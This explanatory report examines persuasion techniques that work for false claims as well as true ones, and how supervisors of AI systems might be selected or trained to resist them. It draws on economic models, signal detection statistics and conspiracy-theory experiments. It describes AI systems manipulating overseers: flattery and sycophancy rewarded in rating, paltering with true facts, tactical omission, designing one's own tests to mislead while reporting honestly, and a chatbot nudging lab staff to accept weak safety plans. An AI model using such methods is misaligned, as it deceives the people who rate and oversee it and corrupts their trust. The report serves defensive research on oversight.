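# Symmetric persuasion: techniques that work for true and false claims alike, and how supervisors can be selected and trained to resist them

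## What is symmetric persuasion, and how is it measured?

A symmetric persuasion technique works almost as well for false claims as for true ones. An asymmetric technique works much better for true claims. Most real arguments fall somewhere in between. Flattery is plausibly symmetric, since a persuader can compliment the listener before making any claim, true or false. A mathematical proof is asymmetric when the reader can check every line, because any proof of a false claim contains an error that the reader could find.

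The distinction matters most when people must judge the work or advice of someone who argues better than they do. Patients, jurors and investors have always been in that position, and AI systems now put many more people in it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than both experts and laypeople in written conversation. If such a system can persuade someone of any claim, true or false, that person's agreement is no evidence that the system is right.

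### Origin of the distinction

Both definitions follow Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (October 2022), a draft proposing that AI systems search for manipulation techniques so that people can learn to recognise them in advance. Its wording of the definitions varies. In the summary, a symmetric technique persuades people of falsehoods "almost as much as of truths", and an asymmetric one works "much better" for truths. In an appendix, a symmetric technique works equally well for both, and an asymmetric one is merely more effective for truths. A technique that persuades 60% of listeners when a claim is true and 50% when it is false would be asymmetric by the appendix's wording and perhaps neither by the summary's. It seems best to treat symmetry as a matter of degree and to measure where each technique falls. When Davidson later posted a revised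 version on a forum for AI alignment research, he thanked fellow researcher Carl Shulman for bringing up many of the ideas in conversation.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used this vocabulary earlier, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), where he sorted the ways of winning a political dispute into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. He was answering writers who had concluded that facts no longer move people and that campaigners should turn to gripping stories and emotional appeals. He objected that the other side can use those too. A public health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. Good film-makers will make both convincing, whatever the facts are. Alexander also classed rhetoric and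 violence as symmetric, and wrote that with such weapons "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence". He classed logical debate as asymmetric because logic done properly can only prove things that are true.

Alexander's weapons favour a side, the "good guys", whereas Davidson's techniques favour a kind of claim. This makes the idea testable, because an experimenter can look up whether a claim is true but not who the good guys are. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, records the writer Davis Kingsley's warning that a weapon can also favour the wrong side. Similarly, some persuasion techniques might work better for falsehoods, and a sound measure has to allow for that.

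Alexander claimed only that logic favours the truth under ideal conditions, among people who are charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allowed that such conditions might never occur. A ten-page proof is strongly asymmetric when a mathematician reads it, because the mathematician will find any bad line, but it may be no more asymmetric than a compliment when the reader can see only that the pages look like mathematics. Symmetry therefore depends on the listener and the subject as well as the technique, so it makes sense to consider training or selecting the listeners.

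### Supervisors and training on human ratings

In this report, a supervisor is a person who evaluates an AI system's work or advice and whose verdict determines which answers earn a reward, which work goes through, or which advice somebody follows. Examples include a crowd worker who compares two chatbot answers, an engineer who approves AI-written code, and a laboratory employee who must judge whether an AI-written safety plan is sound.

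Crowd workers have more influence over language models than their job title suggests, because developers use their judgments to train the models. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's InstructGPT brought to production scale. Annotators rank pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves money by scoring the great majority of answers in place of the raters, and that developers can collect more human ratings as the language model changes.

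In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only as far as the raters prefer true answers. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, confident answers score higher, and the optimisation then pushes the language model to sound confident on every sort of question, including questions that no rater saw.

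Newer methods change the training procedure more than they reduce its dependence on human judgement. Direct preference optimisation, which the same survey covers, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, which reduces human labelling, but people still write the principles. Human comparison also remains in use. In the 2026 document that accompanied its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the things that crowd workers do to improve its models.

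All of this assumes that human judgements, suitably pooled, are a valid signal. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) makes that assumption explicit and cites a review which found that most of the major papers on the method don't report how often raters agree. Agreement figures would help to expose careless raters but not a symmetric technique, because a technique that works on nearly everybody can lead raters to agree on the same wrong answer. Adding more raters averages out their individual errors but doesn't correct a weakness they share.

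A persuadable supervisor does harm in two ways, and Davidson gives both as reasons why people must be able to detect manipulation. During training, the supervisor rewards manipulative work, and the AI system learns to produce more of it. In use, the supervisor accepts bad advice and acts on it. Davidson's main concern in the second case is an AI system that gains power through the people it talks to, such as a chatbot that nudges staff at AI companies into thinking that current safety techniques are good enough. The harms also compound, because the habits of argument that supervisors reward in training are the ones they later meet in use. A mild version of these harms already affects ordinary users. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, in experiments with 2,405 people, users preferred flattering models even though a single flattering exchange made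 them less willing to apologise or repair a relationship.

### Persuasion, manipulation and lying

Writers on AI mostly treat manipulation as a type of persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that anyone can inspect, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that induces false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction and emphasizes that the manipulated person does not fully notice or understand the influence.

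These definitions describe a process. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate the harm in the process from the harm in the outcome. On their account, manipulation always wrongs the person to some degree because it bypasses their reasoning, while harm in the outcome arises only if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Symmetry is instead a comparison of success rates for true and false claims. An experimenter could establish it from a list of which claims people accepted and which were true, without reading the arguments.

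The two ways of sorting overlap heavily in practice, and Davidson sometimes uses "manipulation techniques" as shorthand for symmetric ones. Pressure, flattery and appeals to fear can work even when the claim is false. But the overlap is incomplete, and the most difficult cases for a supervisor fall outside it. Suppose a persuader defending the claim that a software update is safe reports that the update passed 200 automated tests and that two senior engineers have read the code. Both statements are true, but the persuader leaves out that none of the tests covers the part of the program that changed. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and the same two statements would work equally well for an update that really was safe. Jones and Bergen see no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion in such cases, and they give the selective use of facts as an example.

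Alexander's essay cites a real case from the journalist Tim Harford. Tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. A rule against false statements would have allowed all of those studies. Omission can be even harder to catch. Davidson credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the example of an AI system that tactically avoids saying anything good about a group it is undermining. No single passage contains a fault, and only a count over many conversations would reveal the pattern.

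A clear, orderly and confident explanation may help a false claim about as much as a true one, yet no usual definition of manipulation covers it. A supervisor who has learned to spot dishonest methods could still be defenceless against respectable methods that work for true and false claims alike.

In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes, so counting suspicious passages is a poor substitute for measuring what people end up believing. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model instructed to favour one option, and the researchers compared the results with those of a group that had read information cards. This comparison measures how persuasive the model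 was, but testing for symmetry would require claims known to be true or false.

### The truth advantage

To measure symmetry, experimenters use claims they already know to be true or false. A persuader, human or AI, is assigned a claim to argue for, and a judge decides what to believe. The truth advantage is how much more often the persuader succeeds, or how much further the judge's belief moves, when the claim is true than when it is false. It is zero for a perfectly symmetric technique and negative for one that works better for false claims, the kind Kingsley warned about. AI has made arguments very easy to produce, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) argues that under these conditions an asymmetry in favour of truth would "bode well for the information environment".

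The questions must be hard for the measurement to be meaningful. If judges already know the answers, they will reject false claims whatever the persuader does, and a symmetric technique will look asymmetric. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In a trial run, students answered 47% of them correctly, about what guessing would give. Davidson's draft also calls for hard questions, together with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims.

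In the experiment, each judge first answered the questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions by text with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Jones and colleagues measured persuasion in two ways. Persuader success is whether the judge ended up choosing the model's assigned answer. Confidence change is how far the judge moved towards that answer, on a scale from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other. A judge who begins 20% confident in the opposite answer and ends 70% confident in the model's answer has moved 90 points, which the researchers halve to 45 for comparison with other studies.

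A persuader's success must be measured against a baseline, because a judge who is nearly guessing may switch answers by chance. The researchers set the probability of switching by chance at (1 − c)/2, where c is the judge's initial confidence as a fraction. Under this formula, a fully confident judge never switches by chance, a judge with 20% confidence does so 40% of the time, and a judge with no confidence does so half the time. Only success above this baseline counts as persuasion. The baseline matters less for the truth advantage, provided that judges start out about equally confident on the true and false claims.

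Trust also complicates measurement, because a judge who has learned that an adviser is always right will accept its next claim partly on its record rather than its argument. To control for this, Jones and colleagues always had the model argue against the judge's first answer on the question used for their main test. They chose at random whether this would be a question the judge had got right or wrong, so the model's earlier record had no bearing on whether it was now defending a truth. In the first of their four experiments, with feedback after each conversation, this test showed no significant truth advantage.

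A figure of this kind measures the combined effect of all of a persuader's techniques. To test whether flattery is symmetric, an experimenter would have to tell some persuaders to flatter and others not to, for both true and false claims. Comparing finished conversations with and without flattery gives weaker evidence, because a persuader might flatter more when its case is bad.

### Discrimination and response bias

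In an invented example, judges hear arguments for 100 true claims and 100 false ones. When the persuader uses technique A, they accept 80 of the true claims and 75 of the false ones. With technique B, they accept 80 true claims and 30 false ones. The truth advantage is 5 percentage points for technique A and 50 for technique B.

Judges accept true claims equally often under both techniques, but a claim they accept is more likely to be true under technique B. Under technique A, they accept 155 claims, of which 80 (52%) are true, compared with the 50% expected if they chose by flipping a coin. Under technique B, they accept 110 claims, of which 80 (73%) are true.

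Those percentages depend on the mixture of claims as well as on the technique. If 180 of the 200 claims were true and the judges accepted true and false claims at the same rates as before, 91% of the claims they accepted under technique A would be true, barely more than the 90% that were true to begin with. The ratio of the acceptance rate for true claims to the rate for false claims does not change with the mixture. It is 80/75, or 1.07, for technique A and 80/30, or 2.67, for technique B. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by this ratio, so a developer who reads the judges' verdicts under technique A learns almost nothing from them.

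Suppose that two groups of judges, both facing technique A, go through different training. Afterward, the first group accepts 60 true claims and 55 false ones, and the second accepts 78 true claims and 50 false ones. On a test that used only false claims, the groups would appear to have improved about equally, since the first accepts 20 fewer false claims than before and the second accepts 25 fewer. But the first group also accepts 20 fewer true claims, while the second accepts only two fewer.

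Signal detection theory, a body of statistics that grew up around the problem of picking out faint signals from noise, has names for what changed in each group. Discrimination is the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept, or to reject, regardless of truth. The standard measure of discrimination is

d' = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

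where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Behind the formula is a simple picture. After hearing the arguments, a judge finds each claim more or less credible. Credibility varies from claim to claim along one bell curve for the true claims and another, equally wide, for the false ones, and the judge accepts whatever lies above a threshold. The value of d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.

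For technique A, d' is 0.17 before any training (0.842 − 0.674). After training, it is 0.13 for the first group (0.253 − 0.126) and 0.77 for the second (0.772 − 0). For technique B with untrained judges, d' is 1.37 (0.842 + 0.524).

| Invented case | True claims accepted (of 100) | False claims accepted (of 100) | Share of accepted claims that are true | Correct verdicts (of 200) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
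| Technique A, no training | 80 | 75 | 52% | 105 | 0.17 |
| Technique A, more sceptical judges | 60 | 55 | 52% | 105 | 0.13 |
| Technique A, better-discriminating judges | 78 | 50 | 61% | 128 | 0.77 |
| Technique B, no training | 80 | 30 | 73% | 150 | 1.37 |

The sceptical judges reach the same number of correct verdicts as they did before training, but their threshold for accepting a claim is stricter. (Their d' falls slightly although the gap is still 5 points, because the z scale stretches differences far from 50%.) The usual measure of response bias is c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)], in which negative values mean a lean towards acceptance. This c is unrelated to the confidence in the baseline above. After training, c rises from −0.76 to −0.19 in the sceptical group and to −0.39 in the better-discriminating group. The better-discriminating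 judges therefore also became stricter, but most of their gain came from telling true claims from false ones.

Scepticism can be useful when accepting one falsehood could do great damage. For example, when checking a hospital's or bank's code for hidden flaws, it may be right to reject 20 sound pieces of work to stop 20 bad ones. But a supervisor can do this by deciding to be stricter, without special training.

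The formula also cannot distinguish flattery that makes every claim feel more credible from a judge who has grown lax. Flattery shifts both curves upwards together, while laxity lowers the threshold, and the two produce identical counts. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to compare the judges with a group that heard the same claims without the flattery.

Small gaps are also hard to establish. With 100 judgements of each kind, the margin of error on a difference like technique A's is about 11 or 12 points either way, so a measured truth advantage of 5 points could easily reflect a real one of zero or 15. An experiment would need roughly 1,100 judgements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage. A modest experiment that finds no truth advantage therefore rules out one as large as technique B's, but doesn't show that the advantage is zero.

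A persuadable supervisor can do harm both when taking an AI's advice and when rating answers in training, and the difference between discrimination and bias matters more in training. A supervisor taking advice accepts or rejects each piece separately, so a stricter threshold stops at least some bad advice. In training, raters usually choose between two answers and cannot reject both. A general reluctance to believe makes them doubt both answers equally, so it doesn't affect their choice. When a right answer and a wrong answer both use technique A, the same bell-curve model predicts that untrained raters will pick the right one 55% of the time, sceptical raters 54%, and better-discriminating raters 71%.

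## Why would a true claim be easier to defend than a false one?

A persuader can state a false claim as fluently and confidently as a true one. If true claims still win more often, something must make false ones harder to defend, such as the evidence available for them or the way people listen. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, using models in which one speaker knows the facts and one listener acts on what the speaker reveals. This idealised listener knows the speaker's motives and revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The models therefore show how much rationality alone protects a listener from being misled.

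### Words that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what economists now call cheap talk, in which the speaker can send any message without penalty and the listener cannot verify it. They found that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a contractor knows how many days a repair will take, anywhere from 0 to 100 with every length equally likely. The client wants to budget for the true number, and the contractor wants a budget 10 days longer. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 10 days. A client who expected this would subtract 10, the contractor would then add 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. The contractor can still be believed when giving a less exact message, such as "short" for jobs under 30 days and "long" for the rest. The client then budgets 15 days or 65,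 the middle of each range. For a 30-day job, the contractor wants 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The contractor prefers the 15-day budget for shorter jobs and the 65-day budget for longer ones, and so has no reason to lie. But if the contractor wanted 25 extra days or more, the client could not rely on even this two-way message.

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything when the listener wants the same thing, but at the other extreme, where one's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worth no more to either of them than babble.

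Pure assertion gives true claims no advantage over false ones when the persuader wants a claim accepted whether or not it is true. If some wording made a judge more likely to accept a claim, the persuader would use it for true and false claims alike, so a rational judge would learn nothing from it. The same applies to much ordinary persuasion, including a confident tone and unsupported claims of expertise. Real judges may be persuaded by these anyway, but then they will also be persuaded of false claims.

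Lying sometimes has a downside for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying has no such downside, to settings where speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie.

### Evidence that the listener can check

The case for a truth advantage is strongest at that other end. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, for instance because the buyer can check.

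Suppose an independent laboratory has scored a machine from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and a buyer will pay $100 per expected point. The seller can show the laboratory's certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one, and the buyer knows the certificate exists.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect an average score of 3 and pay $300. A seller with a 4 or a 5 could get more by showing the certificate, so those sellers show it. The silent sellers then have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the price for a silent seller falls to $200. A seller with a 3 can now get more by showing the certificate. That leaves scores of 1 and 2 and a price of $150, so the seller with a 2 shows the certificate as well. Only the seller of the worst machine is left, and that seller gets $100 with or without the certificate.

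Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman illustrates its end point with a box labelled "at least six apples". A rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer learns the truth even though the seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, which ought to make concealment as tempting as possible.

If the seller in Milgrom's model offers a claim instead of a machine, true claims have a very large advantage. A persuader with a true claim can produce the evidence for it. One with a false claim must either show evidence that damages the case or withhold it, and the listener takes withholding as a bad sign. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the listener's suspicion, and the buyer in Milgrom's model is extremely sceptical about anything missing.

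The buyer's suspicion has to be well founded, though, and Milgrom points out that his model makes a strong assumption here, which is that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose the laboratory never tested half of the machines, and an untested seller cannot prove it. Out of 100 machines, 50 are untested and worth 3 points on average, and 10 have each score from 1 to 5. If the sellers with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent, the buyer faces 70 silent sellers whose machines average 2.57 points, and pays $257 for each. A seller with a 3 still does better by showing the certificate, so unravelling stops there. The seller of the worst machine now gets $257 for a machine worth $100. Supervisors of AI systems are often in this buyer's position, since they may not know which tests a system ran or which documents it read before it reported.

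Limited attention weakens the truth advantage at least as much. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the available facts, the seller shows the most favourable ones. Suppose that each relevant fact has a 60% chance of looking favourable if a claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, and that the listener has time for three. If only three facts exist, all three will look favourable for 22% of true claims and 6% of false ones, so seeing three favourable facts multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 3.4. If the persuader can choose from 20 facts, at least three will look favourable for practically every true claim and for 99.6% of false ones. Seeing three favourable facts is then almost no evidence that the claim is true, even though all three are accurate. An AI system that can search thousands of documents has far more than 20 facts to choose from.

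Some evidence also takes too long to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers and might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to convey this properly. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that is cheap talk again. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, and a guarantee against breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more. The remedy works only for advice whose failure will eventually become visible, and only if someone can make the adviser pay for that failure.

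Real listeners are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders could report or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and a supervisor who rarely learns which verdicts were mistaken lacks that feedback.

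### Choosing what to investigate

Whoever decides what to investigate can influence even a listener who has perfect judgement and sees every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor and a courtroom judge. Both know that thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. By law the prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, but can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

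With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom it wrongly incriminates. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

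0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The prosecutor wants x, the share of innocent defendants the investigation incriminates, to be as high as possible while at least half of those incriminated are guilty. This gives x = 3/7, or 43%. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

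The judge has made no mistake. Probability theory requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to the initial 30% chance of guilt. They do, because the judge becomes certain of innocence 40% of the time and puts guilt at 50% the other 60% of the time. The prosecutor gains because 50% is just enough to convict, and loses nothing when the judge becomes certain of innocence, since the judge would have acquitted anyway.

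This technique is not symmetric, because the judge accepts the claim of guilt in every case where it is true and in 43% of cases where it is false, a truth advantage of 57 points. Yet the investigation leads to 70 correct verdicts out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number the judge would have reached by acquitting everyone. A technique can therefore have a large truth advantage and still not help the listener judge more accurately, if the persuader has tuned the evidence to what the listener will accept.

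A stricter judge, who convicted only at 90% certainty, would fare better because the prosecutor would have to design an investigation that incriminated at most about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty. Greater strictness mostly trades one kind of error for another when the persuader's technique is fixed, but it also draws out better evidence when the persuader must satisfy the listener's standard.

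The example assumes that the prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with real cases, including *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also mention tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. An AI system that chooses the tests for its own code could be in a similar position. If its tests pass all sound code and 43% of unsound code, it can report every result honestly and still mislead as the prosecutor does. A supervisor would remove the problem by choosing the tests, whereas a rule against lying or omission would not help.

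Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would work better for the speaker, so no prosecutor could get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. A persuader who exceeded such a limit would have to exploit some failure of reasoning in the listener.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Frechette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion into a single framework. The framework varies whether the listener can verify messages and how far the speaker can commit in advance to a way of communicating. Commitment reduces the information that gets through when messages are verifiable, because it lets the speaker escape unravelling, but increases it when they are unverifiable, because it gives words a meaning they would otherwise lack. With full commitment, verifiability does not affect the amount of information that gets through.

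Language models already show some skill at this selective kind of persuasion. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for claims from debate datasets to a small listener model, which stated its position on a seven-point scale. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener an average of 0.23 points in a single round and 1.27 over repeated exchanges. The smallest Llama model tested moved it 0.04 and 0.42. Human annotators found the listener's changes of belief mostly reasonable, but a model is still a stand-in for a person, and the claims were controversial opinions with no answer key, so the results don't establish whether true claims are easier to defend.

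### Are people hard to manipulate?

People are not ideal reasoners, but they may have defences that the economic models leave out. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are vigilant listeners who compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider who is speaking and why, and respond to the quality of an argument. If good arguments are easier to find for true claims, such listeners will give true claims an advantage without working through any game theory.

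In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave an evolutionary reason for optimism, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. She argued that people who could easily be talked into acting against their own interests would have done badly in evolution, so humans should be hard for an untrusted party to manipulate. She limited the argument to short interactions and to changes in behaviour that matter. She thought professed beliefs that mainly signal group loyalty are probably easier to shift, because less depends on them. A crowd worker who gives a wrong answer a high rating may also have little at stake.

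Barnes's argument predicts that people will be hard to persuade, not that true claims will persuade them more than false ones. Strangers couldn't manipulate someone who ignored them all, but their true claims would persuade that person no more than their false ones. In signal detection terms, evolution could have given people a strict threshold for accepting claims without much ability to discriminate true from false. Mercier's account explains why true claims would be more persuasive, but it applies only where listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one, and a supervisor judging work beyond their own expertise often can't.

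Barnes herself raised the main counterpoints. Persuasion has so far been limited by how much personal attention a persuader can give, and friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisers do. AI companions, tutors and assistants could supply that attention for months. In one of her scenarios, an assistant is reliably right about everyday matters that the user can check, so the user comes to trust it more than human friends on questions the user can't check. Vigilance about sources then helps the persuader, because the assistant's well-deserved reputation makes a false claim as credible as a true one. Barnes added that it is easier to train an AI to persuade than to explain correctly.

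A further objection is that evidence protects a listener only if someone checks it, and people can't check much while they are talking, even in a short conversation with a stranger. A persuader who cites a statistic may be quoting a real study, misreading one or inventing it, and the listener hears the same sentence in each case. Until somebody looks it up, the citation gives the listener little reason to believe the claim. The listener can judge whether the argument is coherent, but a coherent argument for a false claim can be built on one false premise. Stopping to check each point would help, but a five-minute conversation would then take an afternoon. An opposing speaker might do some of the checking, unless the argument is too tangled for anyone to find the flaw.

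### When more argument leads away from the truth

Scott Alexander, who had classed logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, later wondered whether it sometimes favors false claims. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* he accepts that unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would lead people to the truth, but not that each additional bit of effort must bring them closer. His example is his own views on the minimum wage. At 15 he thought it obviously helped the poor, at 20 that it obviously hurt them by destroying jobs, and at 25, after reading a couple of studies, that it was probably good again. At 30 he knew of a meta-analysis of 64 studies that found no harm and a review of more than 100 that found serious harm, and he was hopelessly confused.

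His explanation is that some arguments are easier to understand than others. If the easy arguments on a question mostly favour the wrong answer and the hard ones favour the right answer, a listener who can follow only the easy ones will hear a one-sided case for the wrong answer. The truth advantage is then negative, and paying careful attention makes the listener more likely to be misled. Alexander calls such questions epistemic traps.

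Short formats can have the same effect even when the defender of the truth knows the hard argument. Alexander favours paying members of Congress and other high officials $1 million a year. He estimates that this would cost about $2 per taxpayer and thinks it would pay for itself if it improved the officials' decisions even slightly. He expects he would lose this argument on television to anyone who mentioned struggling single mothers.

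In other cases the person who is right can't state the argument. Alexander describes autistic patients who make repetitive movements and can't explain why. He writes that it is easy to argue them into admitting that the movements do more harm than good, and that they then find a different psychiatrist. Neurological theories explain fairly well why the movements help, but most patients don't know them. A supervisor may likewise be right to feel uneasy about a plan, but give way under questioning because they can't say why.

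His largest example is British socialism around 1900, when by his account the better educated people were, the more likely they were to support it. He thinks they were wrong and that the good arguments against central planning came decades later. This is his weakest case, because it rests on his reading of the history and on a political verdict he assumes readers share. But the mechanism doesn't depend on this example. If traps exist, a little more education or ability could make a supervisor easier to mislead on some questions, because they could then follow a sophisticated bad argument but not the reply to it.

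Alexander says none of this is a reason to give up on reasoning. He recommends trying ideas on a small scale first, and leaving unpopular views alone for a while in case better arguments for them turn up. Both suggestions rely on later experience to eventually correct a debate that reached the wrong conclusion.

### Fields without an agreed test

Philosophy offers much less correction of that kind. A rater can report being persuaded by an argument about personal identity, but nobody can look up whether the argument was right, and philosophers disagree about what would settle it. Checkable evidence, warranties and feedback on past mistakes all require an agreed way to find out who was right. Without one, a persuader's claims are close to cheap talk, although listeners can still catch contradictions and invalid steps. Parts of ethics have the same problem, as do some practical judgements, such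 as whether a safety plan will work for a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet.

Experimenters can't measure the truth advantage directly in such fields, but they can still detect some symmetric techniques. Suppose a persuader argues for a philosophical thesis before one group of judges and against it before a similar group, and persuades 70% of the first group and 65% of the second. If either the thesis or its denial is true, the truth advantage on that question is either 5 points or minus 5, so the experimenter knows it is small without knowing which side is true. If the figures were 70% and 20%, the experimenter would know that the technique strongly favours one side, but not whether that side is the true one.

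## Can AI persuade people of false claims as well as of true ones?

Conspiracy theories are a convenient test of the truth advantage, because most are false and a model can argue for a theory with some people and against it with others. Costello and colleagues ran four such experiments for their 2026 paper *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. All of these ratings were between 25 and 75, because the researchers excluded everyone else. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The conversation typically took five to ten minutes, and the participant then rated the theory again.

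### When the model may lie

In the first experiment, the persuader was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it, so the truth advantage was about minus 1.5 points, which is practically zero. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, and the effects were again large and about equal in both directions. OpenAI's default safety training did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories on request.

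The model's claims were less accurate when it promoted a theory. An automated fact-checker scored them from 0 (false) to 100 (true). In the first experiment, they averaged 70 when the model argued for a theory and 79 when it argued against one. In the second, they averaged 77 and 89. On average, listeners still moved as far towards the less accurate case as towards the more accurate one, though a listener who could recognise invented evidence would have had some protection.

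The answer key was imperfect, though, because participants chose their own theories. Common topics included both the Moon landing "hoax" and the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. If a chosen theory is true, a model arguing for it is arguing for a true claim, and averaging such cases in with the rest would make a real truth advantage look smaller than it is.

### When the model may use only accurate claims

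In the third experiment, the researchers used ordinary GPT-4o again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fact-checker's scores rose to about 90 on both sides. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6, so the instruction produced a truth advantage of 6.4 points.

About half of the truth advantage came from the model changing sides. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. Often it opened in favour of the theory, brought in accurate facts, and ended by arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would argue whichever side it was given, the truth advantage was about 3 points.

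Participants were not randomly assigned between the second and third experiments, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But arguing against the theories worked about equally well in both experiments, so differences between the participants probably don't explain why arguing for the theories worked less well in the third.

The third experiment comes close to Milgrom's model of sellers who can withhold facts but not misstate them. Persuaders with false claims would not have convinced the perfectly suspicious buyer in that model. An advantage of 3 points suggests that these listeners were much less suspicious.

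### Paltering

The model could still promote conspiracy theories without inventing anything by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. It was persuasive without many falsehoods even when it was free to use them. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief in the theory rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third.

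True claims can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a persuader wants people to believe, falsely, that the owner of a warehouse had it burned down. The persuader might report that the owner raised the insurance four months before the fire, that the security cameras were off that night, and that three of the safety inspectors responsible for the building left their jobs within a year. All of this could be accurate. But the owner may raise the insurance every spring, the cameras may be off on most nights, and the inspectorate may lose three people in any normal year. Each fact is then just as likely whether or not the owner was responsible for the fire, so none of them is evidence of arson. The persuader never has to say that the facts are connected, because a listener who hears them one after another in a conversation about arson will probably connect them unaided.

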